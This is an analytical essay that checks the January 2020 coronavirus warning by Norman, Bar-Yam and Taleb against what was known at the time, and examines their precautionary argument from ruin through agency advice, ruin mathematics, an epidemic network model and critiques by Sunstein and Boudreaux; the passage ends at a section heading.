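# The January 2020 Coronavirus Warning by Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb as a Test of Reasoning from Ruin

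## The note of 26 January 2020 and what was known that day

*Systemic Risk of Pandemic via Novel Pathogens*, a note by Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb dated 26 January 2020, urged governments to restrict people's movements immediately to hold back the new coronavirus that causes COVID-19. Health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan had reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia less than four weeks earlier. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb argued that outbreaks of this kind belong to a class of risks that can end in ruin, a loss from which the exposed system cannot recover. They held that nobody should decide about such risks by cost-benefit analysis, which weighs gains and losses multiplied by their probabilities, and they did not base their demand on a forecast of deaths. A pandemic followed, and because little in the core of the argument is specific to viruses, its record in 2020 bears on how much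 to trust the same reasoning about other dangers, including advanced artificial intelligence.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is best known for *The Black Swan*, his 2007 book on rare and extreme events. According to The Automatic Earth (2020), a blog that deals largely with finance, he was a professor of risk engineering at New York University, while Yaneer Bar-Yam headed the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) and Joseph Norman was a postdoctoral researcher there. The byline also links Taleb to the firm Universa Investments. NECSI published the note and lists it on its website among its position statements, separately from its analyses. The argument fills one page. A second page lists five references, all to work by at least one of the three authors and none to a study of the new virus.

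### The outbreak on 26 January

The World Health Organization (WHO)'s daily *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) Situation Report* (2020) for 26 January lists 2,014 confirmed cases and 56 deaths. Only 29 of the cases were outside China, in ten countries, and 26 of those patients had travelled from Wuhan. *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, China* (2020), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), gives that morning's count as 2,026 cases in China and twelve other countries and territories, also with 56 deaths.

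By 23 January the Chinese authorities had closed Wuhan's airport and suspended its public transport. A day later similar measures covered at least ten nearby cities and more than 20.5 million people. ECDC described the scale of these measures as unprecedented and their effects as difficult to predict.

WHO's *Novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020) lists 282 confirmed cases on 21 January, 2,014 on the 26th and 7,818 on the 30th. The total nearly quadrupled in the last four days, doubling about every two days. The virus itself was probably spreading more slowly, because, as ECDC pointed out, part of the rise came from better testing and case-finding in China. Even so, small differences in doubling time lead to very different totals. Two thousand infections become 64,000 in a month if they double every six days, and about two million if they double every three.

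How fast an infection multiplies depends in part on R0, the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity. With an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. With an R0 below 1, the chain of infection dies out by itself. *What is Being Done, and What Can be Done* (Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam, 2020), a companion paper to the note with figures as of 26 January, gave a range of 2.6 to 3.8 for the new virus, drawn from different sources. The statement that WHO (2020) issued after its Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January gave a lower, preliminary range of 1.4 to 2.5. The difference grows with each round of infection. In the fifth round after a single case, an R0 of 1.4 leads to about 5 new infections, 2.5 to about 98, and 3.8 to almost 800.

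Nobody knew how deadly the disease was. The usual early measure is the case fatality rate, deaths divided by confirmed cases. WHO's statement of 23 January gave a rate of 4%, but the 17 deaths and 557 cases it reported make 3%. On 27 January, the Pan American Health Organization's *Epidemiological Update* (2020) reported 80 deaths in 2,801 cases, or 2.9%. ECDC cited figures as high as 14% and 15% from counts limited to patients who had already recovered or died, or to patients in hospital, and warned that nobody could yet infer severity from any of them.

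Two opposite errors affect such a rate. Some patients counted as living will later die, so the early rate is too low. But many infected people never get a test, so the rate overstates an infected person's risk of dying. The infection fatality rate, deaths divided by all infections, corrects for the second error. Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), a commentary of 23 January from the London policy institute, mentions an Imperial College model that put the number of cases at up to 1,700, when laboratories had confirmed just over 500. Dividing the same 17 deaths by 1,700 infections gives 1% instead of 3%. Norman and colleagues mention only the first error.

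The statistical idea most important to the note is the fat tail. A distribution has a fat tail when a single extreme event can dominate the total. Human height does not have one, so adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand hardly changes the average. Outbreak deaths can be far more uneven. If nine outbreaks kill ten people each and a tenth kills 10,000, the average is 1,009 deaths, but someone who had seen only the first nine would expect ten. Estimates of the average based on past outbreaks are therefore unreliable, and usually too low.

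### The argument step by step

Norman and colleagues do not number their steps, but the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The outbreak is fat-tailed. Travel connects the world's populations more closely than ever, and spread grows more than in proportion to the connections, so conventional risk management does not fit.
2. Risks of ruin are exempt from cost-benefit analysis. Humanity will very probably survive any one such event, but its chance of surviving repeated exposure falls eventually to zero. Individuals with short lives may run repeated risks; humanity as a whole must not run this kind.
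3. Early estimates are too low. Historical rates of spread come from a less connected world, a few "superspreaders" who infect very many people distort the measurement of R0, and deaths lag behind cases.
4. Uncertainty mostly makes matters worse. If people without symptoms can pass on the virus, for instance, temperature checks at ports may fail.
5. Isolating patients, tracing their contacts and monitoring them will not stop a pandemic, because mass infection quickly overwhelms those who do the work.
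6. Governments must therefore restrict movement in the early stages of an outbreak, above all while they know little about the pathogen.

The second step is the authors' version of the precautionary principle, which they set out in a longer 2014 paper with two co-authors. It applies only where harm could be systemic and irreversible. In the note, they express this condition in technical terms by requiring that the risk be non-ergodic, meaning that an average over many parallel cases does not describe what happens to one party exposed again and again.

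To illustrate the third step's claim about superspreaders, suppose ten patients infect twenty people in total, so the true average is 2. Eight of them infect nobody, one infects two people and one infects eighteen. A researcher who traces three of the ten at random will miss the last patient seven times out of ten, and will then estimate the average at 0.67 or less. The other three times, the estimate will be 6 or more. Over many such studies the errors cancel out, so the note's phrase "biased downwards" is too strong for a plain sample average. But most small samples do give estimates that are too low, and researchers have only small samples in the first weeks of an epidemic.

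The authors' reason for the fourth step is that the processes are "convex to uncertainty". Harm is convex in this sense when it grows faster than its cause, so uncertainty about the cause raises the expected harm. If R0 is certainly 2.5, the fifth round of infections from one case numbers about 98. If R0 is equally likely to be 2 or 3, the expected number in the fifth round is the average of 32 and 243, about 138. The uncertainty adds about 40 expected infections, even though R0 is as likely to be below 2.5 as above it.

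Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb also make two claims that are separate from this chain. The first is that rising travel brings the world close to a transition beyond which extinction becomes certain, because pathogens spread fast and the worse ones outcompete the others. This is the most dramatic sentence in the note, and they support it only with a 2006 physics paper on a predator-prey model. The second is that the belief that nothing can be done is mistaken, because well-chosen extraordinary measures can have a very large effect.

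The third, fourth and fifth steps are claims about epidemics that events could confirm or contradict, but the second is a rule for making decisions. No single outbreak can show whether that rule is right, since Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb say that humanity would very probably survive any one event. They do not claim that the coronavirus would cause an extinction. They write that failing to reduce mobility will "eventually cost everything—if not from this event, then one in the future".

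The last step also assumes that restricting movement works, which the earlier steps do not establish. Norman and colleagues partly justify this assumption by arguing that a virus spreads through contact between people in physical space, so reducing contact helps whatever the virus's properties. They call this the only approach robust to errors about those properties, but they cite no case in which it had succeeded. In their opening paragraph, they report doubts that China's closures would be effective, because infected travellers had already reached many countries.

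### What the health agencies advised

Between 22 and 31 January the agencies raised their level of alarm, but their advice on travel between countries changed much less. WHO raises a formal alarm by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". The Emergency Committee split over the declaration on 22 January and again the next day. Several members thought it was too early, since the declaration has no intermediate level. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, declined to make it. He said the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one, according to Healio's *WHO* (2020), a medical news report.

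A week later, he and the committee had changed their minds because of the numbers. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020), from 30 January, records 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, 83 cases in 18 other countries, and the declaration of the emergency. The committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced contacts and promoted social distancing in proportion to the risk. According to the note's fifth step, mass infection would overwhelm isolation and tracing.

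On 24 January, WHO (2020) advised against "any restrictions of international traffic", given the information then available. On 27 January, the day after the note, WHO (2020) again asked countries to limit the export and import of the disease "without unnecessary restrictions". Its declaration of 30 January also recommended no travel or trade restrictions, and reminded governments that if they held up international traffic for more than 24 hours, they had to give WHO a public health justification within 48 hours. The next day, Tedros wrote in a post reproduced in LinksMedicus' *WHO Advises Against any Restrictions of International Traffic* (2020) that travel restrictions can do more harm than good because they hinder the sharing of information, disrupt medical supply chains and damage economies.

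WHO (2020) explained its reasons more fully in its advice of 29 February, which held that restrictions on movement are ineffective in most situations and may divert resources from other measures. It allowed one exception, close to the point Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb had made. Restrictions at the very start of an outbreak may buy time to prepare, "even if only a few days". By then 38 countries had reported measures that significantly interfered with travel. Caixin's *WHO Cautions Against Travel, Trade Restrictions as It Declares Coronavirus Emergency* (2020) reports that many governments were already limiting travel to China on the day of the January declaration.

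WHO did not object to China's domestic measures. The committee praised them as good for the rest of the world, and Tedros said on 23 January that he hoped they would be "both effective and short in their duration". Inquirer's *WHO won’t recommend restrictions on travel, trade over new coronavirus* (2020) reports this remark alongside his refusal to recommend anything broader. So WHO and Norman and colleagues disagreed about places with few or no known cases.

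By 26 January, according to ECDC, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had raised its travel notice to level 3 and was telling travellers to avoid non-essential trips to Hubei, the province around Wuhan. By the end of the month the warning covered all of China. It was only advice and did not close the borders.

The European assessments are the most useful to compare with the note because they raise the same concern. In its *Rapid Risk Assessment* (2020) of 22 January, ECDC already rated the potential impact as high and further global spread as likely, but considered it unlikely that a case reported in the EU would lead to others there. On 26 January, ECDC judged sustained spread in Europe unlikely if hospitals detected cases in time and controlled infection rigorously. If they detected cases late, or if people with mild or no symptoms could transmit the virus, it judged the likelihood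 of further community spread to be very high. It nonetheless recommended only 14 days of follow-up, not quarantine, for contacts without symptoms.

The next assessment, ECDC's *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, China* (2020) of 31 January, gave an R0 of 2.2, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3.9. It estimated that about 75% of infected travellers from affected Chinese cities would arrive while incubating the disease and pass through screening undetected. If the virus took hold outside Hubei, containment might delay its arrival in European communities by "some days or weeks". As before, the assessment rated the likelihood of sustained spread in Europe "very low to low", provided that cases were detected early.

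The Chatham House article, published around the same time, recommended a precautionary approach while the uncertainty lasted but also warned against overreaction. A commentary of 24 January in the New England Journal of Medicine, summarised in the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *A Novel Coronavirus Emerging in China* (2020), suggested that the virus might spread more widely because it seemed less severe than SARS, the coronavirus that killed nearly 800 people in 2003.

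Officials and the three authors thus agreed that temperature screening was of doubtful value and that transmission without symptoms would change the situation. They disagreed about what to do while this was still unknown. ECDC and WHO based measures on the information then available and expected to revise them as more came in. Norman and colleagues treated the lack of information as a reason to act, because the number of infections might double several times before the answer arrived.

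### The companion paper

The paper written with Chen Shen, also of NECSI, is the more practical of the two. Shen and colleagues explain why they expected the methods that had worked against SARS to fail this time. They put the new virus's incubation period at around two weeks (WHO's range that day was 2 to 10 days). Its first symptoms were mild and indistinct, and it might be contagious before they appeared, so a carrier could infect many people before anyone noticed. Wuhan was also a travel hub, and the closures fell in a holiday season with an expected three billion trips.

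Their remedy is to treat communities the way doctors treat patients. A neighbourhood, city or country is classed as free of infection, exposed or infected, and an infected one is isolated while outsiders bring it food and medical care without contact. The approach is modelled on Chinese government guidance, which the paper roughly translates. The guidance sorted communities into three types: those with no cases, those with one case in the past 14 days and no more since, and those with two or more cases and possible spread. The first type was to keep the virus out, the second was also to manage close contacts, and the third was to be blockaded, with limits on gatherings.

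Shen and colleagues are more open than the note about the drawbacks of restricting contact. They acknowledge a history of public health concerns about isolating whole communities, and say that doing it badly would cause unintended harm. They add that drastic cuts in contact can last only a short time before supplies have to come in. They also report that in the first days Wuhan had a brief food shortage with hoarding, pharmacies had no masks, and hospitals were so crowded that they had become places of infection.

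### How the authors later described the note, and what it did not contain

In March 2020, Taleb and Bar-Yam returned to the note in a Guardian article against British policy, *The UK's coronavirus policy may sound scientific. It isn't*. They date the note to 25 January, a minor difference from the document's own date of 26 January, and describe it as "urging caution", a mild phrase for a text that calls for "drastically pruning contact networks". They write that when the note appeared, the virus had reportedly infected fewer than 2,000 people and killed fewer than 60.

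Taleb went further on Bloomberg Television on 31 March. "We issued our warning that, effectively, you should kill it in the egg," he said, as quoted in The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan*, and he added that governments unwilling to spend pennies in January would now spend trillions. The phrase about the egg is not in the note, whose wording is less definite. The note refers to reducing connectivity "temporarily to slow flows" of people who might be contagious, which describes delay. It also refers to measures needed because tracing cannot be relied on to stop a pandemic, which suggests something closer to elimination. The companion paper supports Taleb's version better, since it states explicitly that cutting the transmission network can be necessary to stop an outbreak. His remark about pennies and trillions also compares costs, a kind of reasoning that the note sets aside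 when the risk is one of ruin.

In several respects, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb committed themselves to little in January that can be scored against later events. Their note does not forecast deaths or infections, with or without restrictions. It gives no value for R0 or the fatality rate, only the direction in which they thought published estimates erred. It does not specify which borders to close, or to whom, or how far to reduce movement inside a country that had not yet found a case. It also does not estimate the cost of the restrictions, conceding only that they would cost "something".

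The note also sets no duration for the restrictions. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb describe them as temporary, place them in the early stages of an outbreak and treat their cost as short-term, but give no number of days or weeks. They also don't say when to end the restrictions. They give no level of cases at which movement may resume, and no instruction for a government that closes its borders and finds the virus already inside. A reader could infer from their remark that restrictions matter most while the parameters of the pathogen are unknown that governments could relax them once researchers had measured R0 and the fatality rate, but the authors do not draw that inference.

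## The argument from ruin

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb give their rule against cost-benefit analysis one paragraph and refer readers to an earlier paper for the reasoning. They wrote that paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), with the philosopher Rupert Read and the mathematician Raphael Douady. In it, the five try to give precaution a mathematical basis. They mainly apply the argument to genetically modified crops, but they also list pandemics among the shocks that no longer stay local in a tightly connected world.

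The idea of precaution is older. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums it up as "better safe than sorry" and gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. There is disagreement about how to turn that intuition into a rule. Taleb and his co-authors defend a version in which anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of severe public harm must first show, with near-certainty, that it is safe. They want governments to invoke this rule only in extreme situations, and most of their paper explains which situations those are.

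### Harm and ruin

The paper's standard example of ruin is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the game. His skill and the winnings he might have made the next day no longer matter. In mathematical terms, he has hit an absorbing barrier, a state that a process cannot leave once it enters, as a species does when it goes extinct.

An absorbing barrier makes a risk non-ergodic. Suppose a game of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, pays each survivor a million dollars. If 600 people play once, about 100 die, and the average winnings are about $830,000 per person. One person who plays 20 times has a 2.6% chance of surviving. The average over the crowd is correct, but it doesn't tell that person what to expect. Humanity is like the single player because it has no copies that could carry on if it died out.

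Taleb and colleagues then argue that ruin is an infinite harm. They measure harm by adding up destruction for as long as it lasts. Earthquake damage is finite because people rebuild, but extinction is permanent, so they count its harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite result, which no finite gain can outweigh. Cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer, and the only strategy left is to avoid every action that could end in ruin.

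They confine this reasoning to one kind of risk. A table in the paper sorts risks by whether their tails are thin or fat, and by whether the exposure is local or systemic, meaning that harm in one place spreads to the rest:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle |

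Taleb and colleagues leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis because a reactor accident can do great damage, but only in one region. They put genetically modified crops under the precautionary principle because the crops can breed with wild plants, spread beyond anyone's control and enter most of the food supply. They reject the argument that the crops are safe because WHO has never found evidence of ill effects, which in their view confuses absence of evidence with evidence of absence. On this reasoning, a clean record does little to move a risk out of the bottom right corner of the table.

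### The ruin formula and what it assumes

The mathematical core of the argument is short. Let p be the chance that one exposure ends in ruin, so that the chance of surviving it is 1 − p. If p is the same every time, the chance of surviving n exposures is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Taleb and colleagues give one in ten thousand as an example of a small risk. If each exposure carries that risk, the chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and more than 99% after 50,000. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

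This conclusion goes further than the formula, since a single exposure at one in ten thousand still carries only that risk. To get from one exposure to many, they argue that whatever makes the risk reasonable once also makes it reasonable each time after that. This is a good argument against judging each exposure separately, but it does not rule out a limit on the total. A government could accept ten such exposures and no more, which together carry a risk of about 0.1%.

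The formula also assumes that p does not fall. Suppose instead that the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later exposure carries half the risk of the one before. The risks add up to 2%, and the chance of ruin cannot exceed that sum, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. More generally, survival forever has a positive probability if each risk is below 100% and the risks add up to a finite total. If their sum grows without limit, ruin is certain in the end, even when each risk is smaller than the last. This happens, for example, when the risk is 1% divided by the number of the exposure (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.33%). The table gives the chance of ruin in the three cases.

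| Exposures | Risk constant at 1 in 10,000 | Risk starts at 1% and halves each time | Risk is 1% divided by the exposure's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 2.0% | 13% |
| Without end | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |

Which column describes pandemics is an empirical question. Vaccines, faster detection and better hospitals could lower the risk from each outbreak to the next, while denser travel could raise it. Even if ruin is certain eventually, it may be very far away. If the world faces one dangerous outbreak every ten years, and each carries a one in 10,000 risk of ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin takes about 100,000 years to reach 63%. At a risk of 1% per outbreak, it takes about 1,000 years.

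The same arithmetic applies to restrictions on movement, which can reduce p but hardly to zero. If they cut it from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand and it stays there, ruin remains certain in the long run, but the average wait for it grows from 10,000 exposures to 100,000. That gain would be enormous but finite, and the theorem alone does not establish how much a government should sacrifice for it.

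### The transition to extinction

Norman and his co-authors do have a reason to think that p is rising. They base their claim that the world is close to a transition to extinction on a model from *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system* (2006), by Erik Rauch, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Bar-Yam. The model can represent predators and prey or pathogens and hosts.

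The model world is a square grid. Each site is empty, holds a healthy host or holds an infected one. At every step, three things can happen:

- A healthy host reproduces into a linked empty site, with a fixed probability.
- The pathogen spreads from an infected host to a linked healthy one, with a probability that depends on the strain.
- An infected host dies, with another fixed probability, and leaves its site empty.

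Now and then the pathogen mutates, and the new strain spreads slightly faster or slightly slower than its parent.

When sites are linked only to their four neighbours, selection over many generations favours pathogens that do not kill off all their hosts. A fast-spreading strain outcompetes its rivals for a while, but it then kills all the hosts within reach and dies out with them, while slower strains survive elsewhere. Healthy hosts later refill the empty patch.

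Rauch and Bar-Yam then rewired some of the links at random to join distant sites, much as air routes join distant cities. An aggressive strain could now escape the patch it was destroying and start again in a fresh one. A few such links made little difference, and pathogen and host still coexisted for the full 100,000 generations of a run. But the outcome changed abruptly at a critical share of long-range links, beyond which the aggressive strains replaced the others everywhere, exhausted the hosts and died out themselves.

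The threshold depends heavily on the settings. With a very deadly pathogen and slowly reproducing hosts, one long-range link in 10,000 was enough to tip the system. With a less deadly pathogen and faster-reproducing hosts, it took 45% of the links, and in one setting the system remained stable however many links the modellers rewired. They found a similarly wide range in a version where only the pathogen travels, each time to a random site.

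The model therefore supports the idea that danger can rise suddenly as travel grows, but it does not show which side of the threshold the real world is on. In *Transition to extinction*, Bar-Yam (2016) asks how close we are to the tipping point and answers, "We don't know". He adds that researchers still need to study where the transition would lie for our world. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb also cite this article, yet they describe the world as "close to" the transition and report no new measurement that would explain the change.

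The 2006 conclusion was also milder. In it, Rauch and Bar-Yam write of the pathogen's extinction and the "decimation" of its hosts, and warn that human beings may "suffer large pandemics". The New England Complex Systems Institute likewise wrote of a "devastating pandemic" in its publicity for the paper. Rauch and Bar-Yam mention that the hosts sometimes die out too, but in Bar-Yam's article ten years later, the entire host population dies whenever travel passes the critical point.

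The model omits several features of human disease. Infected hosts never recover or become immune, so every strain eventually kills everyone it infects. Hosts do not evolve resistance, which Rauch and Bar-Yam justify by pointing out that new pathogens evolve much faster than their hosts. They also do not change their behaviour. Bar-Yam concedes this last omission and gives an example of why it matters. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, many airlines reduced or stopped flights to the region, and he considers this a possible reason why so few cases occurred elsewhere.

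If people cut long-range links when a disease becomes frightening, the links disappear just when an aggressive strain depends on them to spread. Bar-Yam therefore presents the model as showing what will happen "unless we respond fast enough and well enough". Such a conditional warning supports the note's advice to reduce travel better than it supports the statement that extinction is near.

### Whether the coronavirus met the authors' own condition

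WHO's first full estimate of the pandemic's toll was 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million, according to UN News' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*. Excess deaths are those above the number expected without the pandemic. Medical Xpress' *COVID killed some 15 million in 2020-21* (2022) calculated that this was about one person in 500. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths through the end of 2023, more than three times the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19. Those 22.1 million deaths equal 0.28% of the 2020 world population of about 7.8 billion, or one person in 350.

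Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full or care broke down. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* counts only deaths from the disease itself and estimates 18.0 million for the same four years, or 0.23% of the population. These figures come from models as well as death records, because only one country in three has high-quality mortality data, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). But no plausible correction would bring the toll anywhere near extinction. In 2021, the worst year, 10.4 million more people died than expected, which raised the world's deaths by 17.9%. By 2023 the excess had fallen to 3.3 million.

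The pandemic was a catastrophe on a scale that few people alive had seen, and humanity recovered from it. This does not refute Norman and colleagues, who expected humanity to recover from any single event. Taleb and colleagues had made the general point in 2014 with the example of Russian roulette, where one player's survival does not show that the game is safe.

The reply is sound, but it protects the argument only if the coronavirus carried some real chance of ruin, however small, and that is hard to establish. The highest of the early fatality figures was 15%, which ECDC cited from counts of hospital patients. If the virus had infected every person on Earth and killed 15% of them, about 1.2 billion people would have died and 6.6 billion would have lived. Extinction would have required the virus to become much deadlier, or the deaths to bring down the systems that keep the survivors alive.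 The note's argument for the first possibility is the 2006 model, and it gives no argument for the second.

Norman and colleagues could answer that the condition applies to new pathogens as a class. Nobody can tell in the first weeks which outbreak will be the fatal one, so governments must treat every outbreak as if it were. This is the most reasonable reading of the note, and it fits their warning about future outbreaks. But the argument then depends on a different p, the chance that a newly discovered pathogen, picked before anyone has measured it, will end humanity. Norman and colleagues do not estimate this chance, and governments that followed the argument would also impose restrictions for all the outbreaks that would have come to little.

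The 2014 paper defines its scope in more than one way. Its introduction reserves the principle for "total irreversible ruin, such as the extinction of human beings", but also refers to protecting society "or a significant segment of it", and the only conditions in its table of risks are fat tails and systemic exposure. The coronavirus clearly met the broader description, because it spread everywhere and a single outbreak of this size outweighs many small ones. It probably did not meet the narrower one. But the proof that costs and benefits do not matter depends on infinite harm, which only the narrower description involves. A loss of 0.28% of the population, or even 15%, is finite, so the proof does not rule out weighing it against other things.

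### Infinite costs and remote possibilities

Treating a harm as infinite causes problems even when the risk really is extinction. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of infinite harm has the same infinite expected harm as a one-in-a-trillion chance, so a government with money for only one safety programme would have no reason to spend it on the more likely catastrophe. If every available course, including doing nothing, carries some chance of extinction, then they all have infinite expected harm and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them. Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

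Taleb and colleagues discuss several versions of the complaint. One is that they would have to act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, and they reply that it could harm only people at Loch Ness. Another is that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. They reply that life has survived trillions of small disturbances over three billion years, which they take as statistical evidence that such risks are "practically of probability zero".

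That is a sensible answer, but it is a judgement about probability, and practically zero is not zero. It also conflicts with their claim elsewhere in the same paper that even a probability expected to be zero produces infinities if there is any uncertainty about it. If any uncertainty is enough, the objection about scratching one's nose still stands. If some risks are small enough to ignore, someone has to estimate whether a given risk is above the threshold. Pandemics may easily exceed it, since diseases do spread round the world and kill millions. For more speculative dangers, the whole dispute would be about where to set the threshold.

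The claim that extinction would be an infinite loss also conflicts with the ruin theorem. Extinction destroys an infinite future only if humanity would otherwise have had one. Suppose that other dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, add up to a constant extinction risk of one in ten thousand per year. By the theorem, humanity is then certain to die out eventually, after 10,000 years on average. Extinction today would take away those 10,000 years, which for 7.8 billion people is an immense but finite loss of 78 trillion years of life. The loss would be infinite only if all the other risks of ruin disappeared, or shrank fast enough for their sum over time to stay finite.

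Treating extinction as a finite loss preserves most of what is persuasive in the argument. On these figures, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction has an expected loss of 7.8 billion years of life, which would justify very expensive precautions. A one-in-a-trillion chance has an expected loss of 78 years, about one lifetime, and would justify almost none, so remote possibilities no longer decide everything. But the argument can no longer exempt ruin from cost-benefit analysis, because it now relies on comparing the expected loss with the cost of precautions.

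The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Taleb and colleagues criticise by name, has defended a precautionary principle that does not rely on infinite harm. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that precautions against the worst case make sense in certain conditions. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is. Politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of precautions are immediate and the benefits come much later. In some situations, nobody can assign probabilities at all. All three considerations applied to some degree in January 2020. They favour early action, but a government can accept them and still weigh the downsides of acting.

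### Restrictions as a risk of their own

Sunstein is better known for his attack on the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) argues that this form is "literally paralyzing", because every step, including inaction, creates a risk. A rule against taking risks then forbids regulation, the absence of regulation and everything in between. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein agrees that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense. He objects that the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk and overlook the others.

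Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish thin tails from fat ones and local harm from global ruin. Crossing the road is risky, but one death on the road does not cause others. A principle that forbids only systemic ruin permits nearly everything people ordinarily do, so it is not paralysing. The reply works whenever only one of the options could lead to ruin. For instance, they think that planting genetically modified crops could cause a catastrophe and that going without them could not.

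In a pandemic it is less clear that only one choice risks ruin. Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, used the precautionary principle against lockdowns in Cafe Hayek's *The Precautionary Principle Devours Itself*, a letter written about 15 months into the pandemic response. He wrote that the principle's defenders want to ignore the harm from restrictions in order to escape potentially gigantic harm from the virus. By the same logic, he argued, he could ignore the harm from the virus in order to escape potentially gigantic harm from lockdowns, which were also sudden, unprecedented and of unknown effect. In Cafe Hayek's *More on the Precautionary Principle Devouring Itself*, he describes humanity in early 2020 as facing two novel dangers and recognising only one.

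Defenders of the note have two good answers. First, Boudreaux criticizes months-long lockdowns across the world, whereas Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb asked for temporary limits on movement early in an outbreak, partly to make longer restrictions unnecessary. Second, a government can lift a travel ban the day after it proves to be a mistake, but nobody can remove a virus that has reached every continent. Some losses from restrictions are permanent, including any deaths they cause, but the restrictions themselves are not an absorbing barrier.

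Temporary restrictions are reversible, so they fall outside the principle on the narrow definition of ruin. But from what was known about the coronavirus, humanity could recover from it too, unless one of the unproven routes to extinction was open. The principle therefore has little bearing on either danger under the narrow definition. The broad definition requires only fat tails and systemic exposure, so it covers both the virus and a simultaneous halt to much of the world's trade and travel, and the principle would forbid both. Taleb and colleagues themselves use the 2008 financial crisis as an example of how interdependence turns a local shock into a global one.

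One can resolve this by comparing how likely each danger is to become catastrophic, how fast it grows and how easily a government can change course. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* takes a similar position on decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities. It identifies serious problems with the tempting choice of eliminating the worst case if doing so imposes high risks and costs, removes large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own.

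Boudreaux's own rule has the opposite weakness. He would resist a novel and possibly dangerous measure until a careful calculation shows that its benefits probably exceed its costs, but an epidemic keeps growing in the meantime. If infections double every three days, they increase 128-fold during a calculation that takes three weeks. He accepts that a greater and more immediate danger justifies more speed, so his position is closer to the note's than his tone suggests. But while the numbers are still missing, he expects whoever would restrict freedom to prove their case, whereas Norman and his co-authors put that burden on whoever would let people go on travelling.

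### Removing threats and building barriers

The 2014 paper places the burden of proof elsewhere, on "those proposing an action". This is simple for genetically modified crops, because caution means not introducing them. In January 2020 caution meant closing airports and keeping people apart, so the burden would not have fallen on governments that did nothing. In their note, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb reversed the direction of the principle without commenting on it.

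Taleb and colleagues warn against this step in their earlier paper. They call it unjustified and dangerous to prevent harm "by additional intervention", because the indirect effects are likely to create the very risks the intervention was meant to avert. Even when the threat of ruin is real, positive action against it may bring new systemic risks. They argue that preventive action should work by removing something, which they call *via negativa*. They would rather society stop an activity that feeds the threat than add a new structure. Where a threat is not systemic, they expect overreaction to do more harm than good.

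On its own, this passage would count heavily against emergency measures, but the same section of the paper endorses "boundaries, barriers and separations" that stop shocks from spreading through an overly connected system. A pandemic is clearly such a shock, and a travel restriction is such a barrier. The restriction can also pass as a removal, because flights between distant cities carry the infection. The note is therefore consistent with the earlier paper on this point.

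The fit is worse for measures that go beyond cutting links. As Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam acknowledge in the companion paper, a sealed city needs police at its edges and someone to bring in food and medicine. This is a new and complicated arrangement made in a hurry, so the 2014 warning about unforeseen consequences fully applies. Where barriers are impossible or have unwanted effects, Taleb and colleagues ask for actions whose global harm scientists have evaluated with "meticulously validated" analysis, a standard no government could have met in the last week of January 2020.

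The principle therefore favours restrictions that are simple, that mostly stop people from doing something, and that a single country or region can adopt on its own. The authors argue that progress comes from small trials whose failures stay local and which the rest of the system can learn from. A country that closes its borders too early bears most of the harm itself, and its neighbours can watch the results. If all countries impose the same closure in the same week, they have nobody to learn from, and any mistake in the design affects everyone.

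## The note's claims about the virus, checked against later measurements

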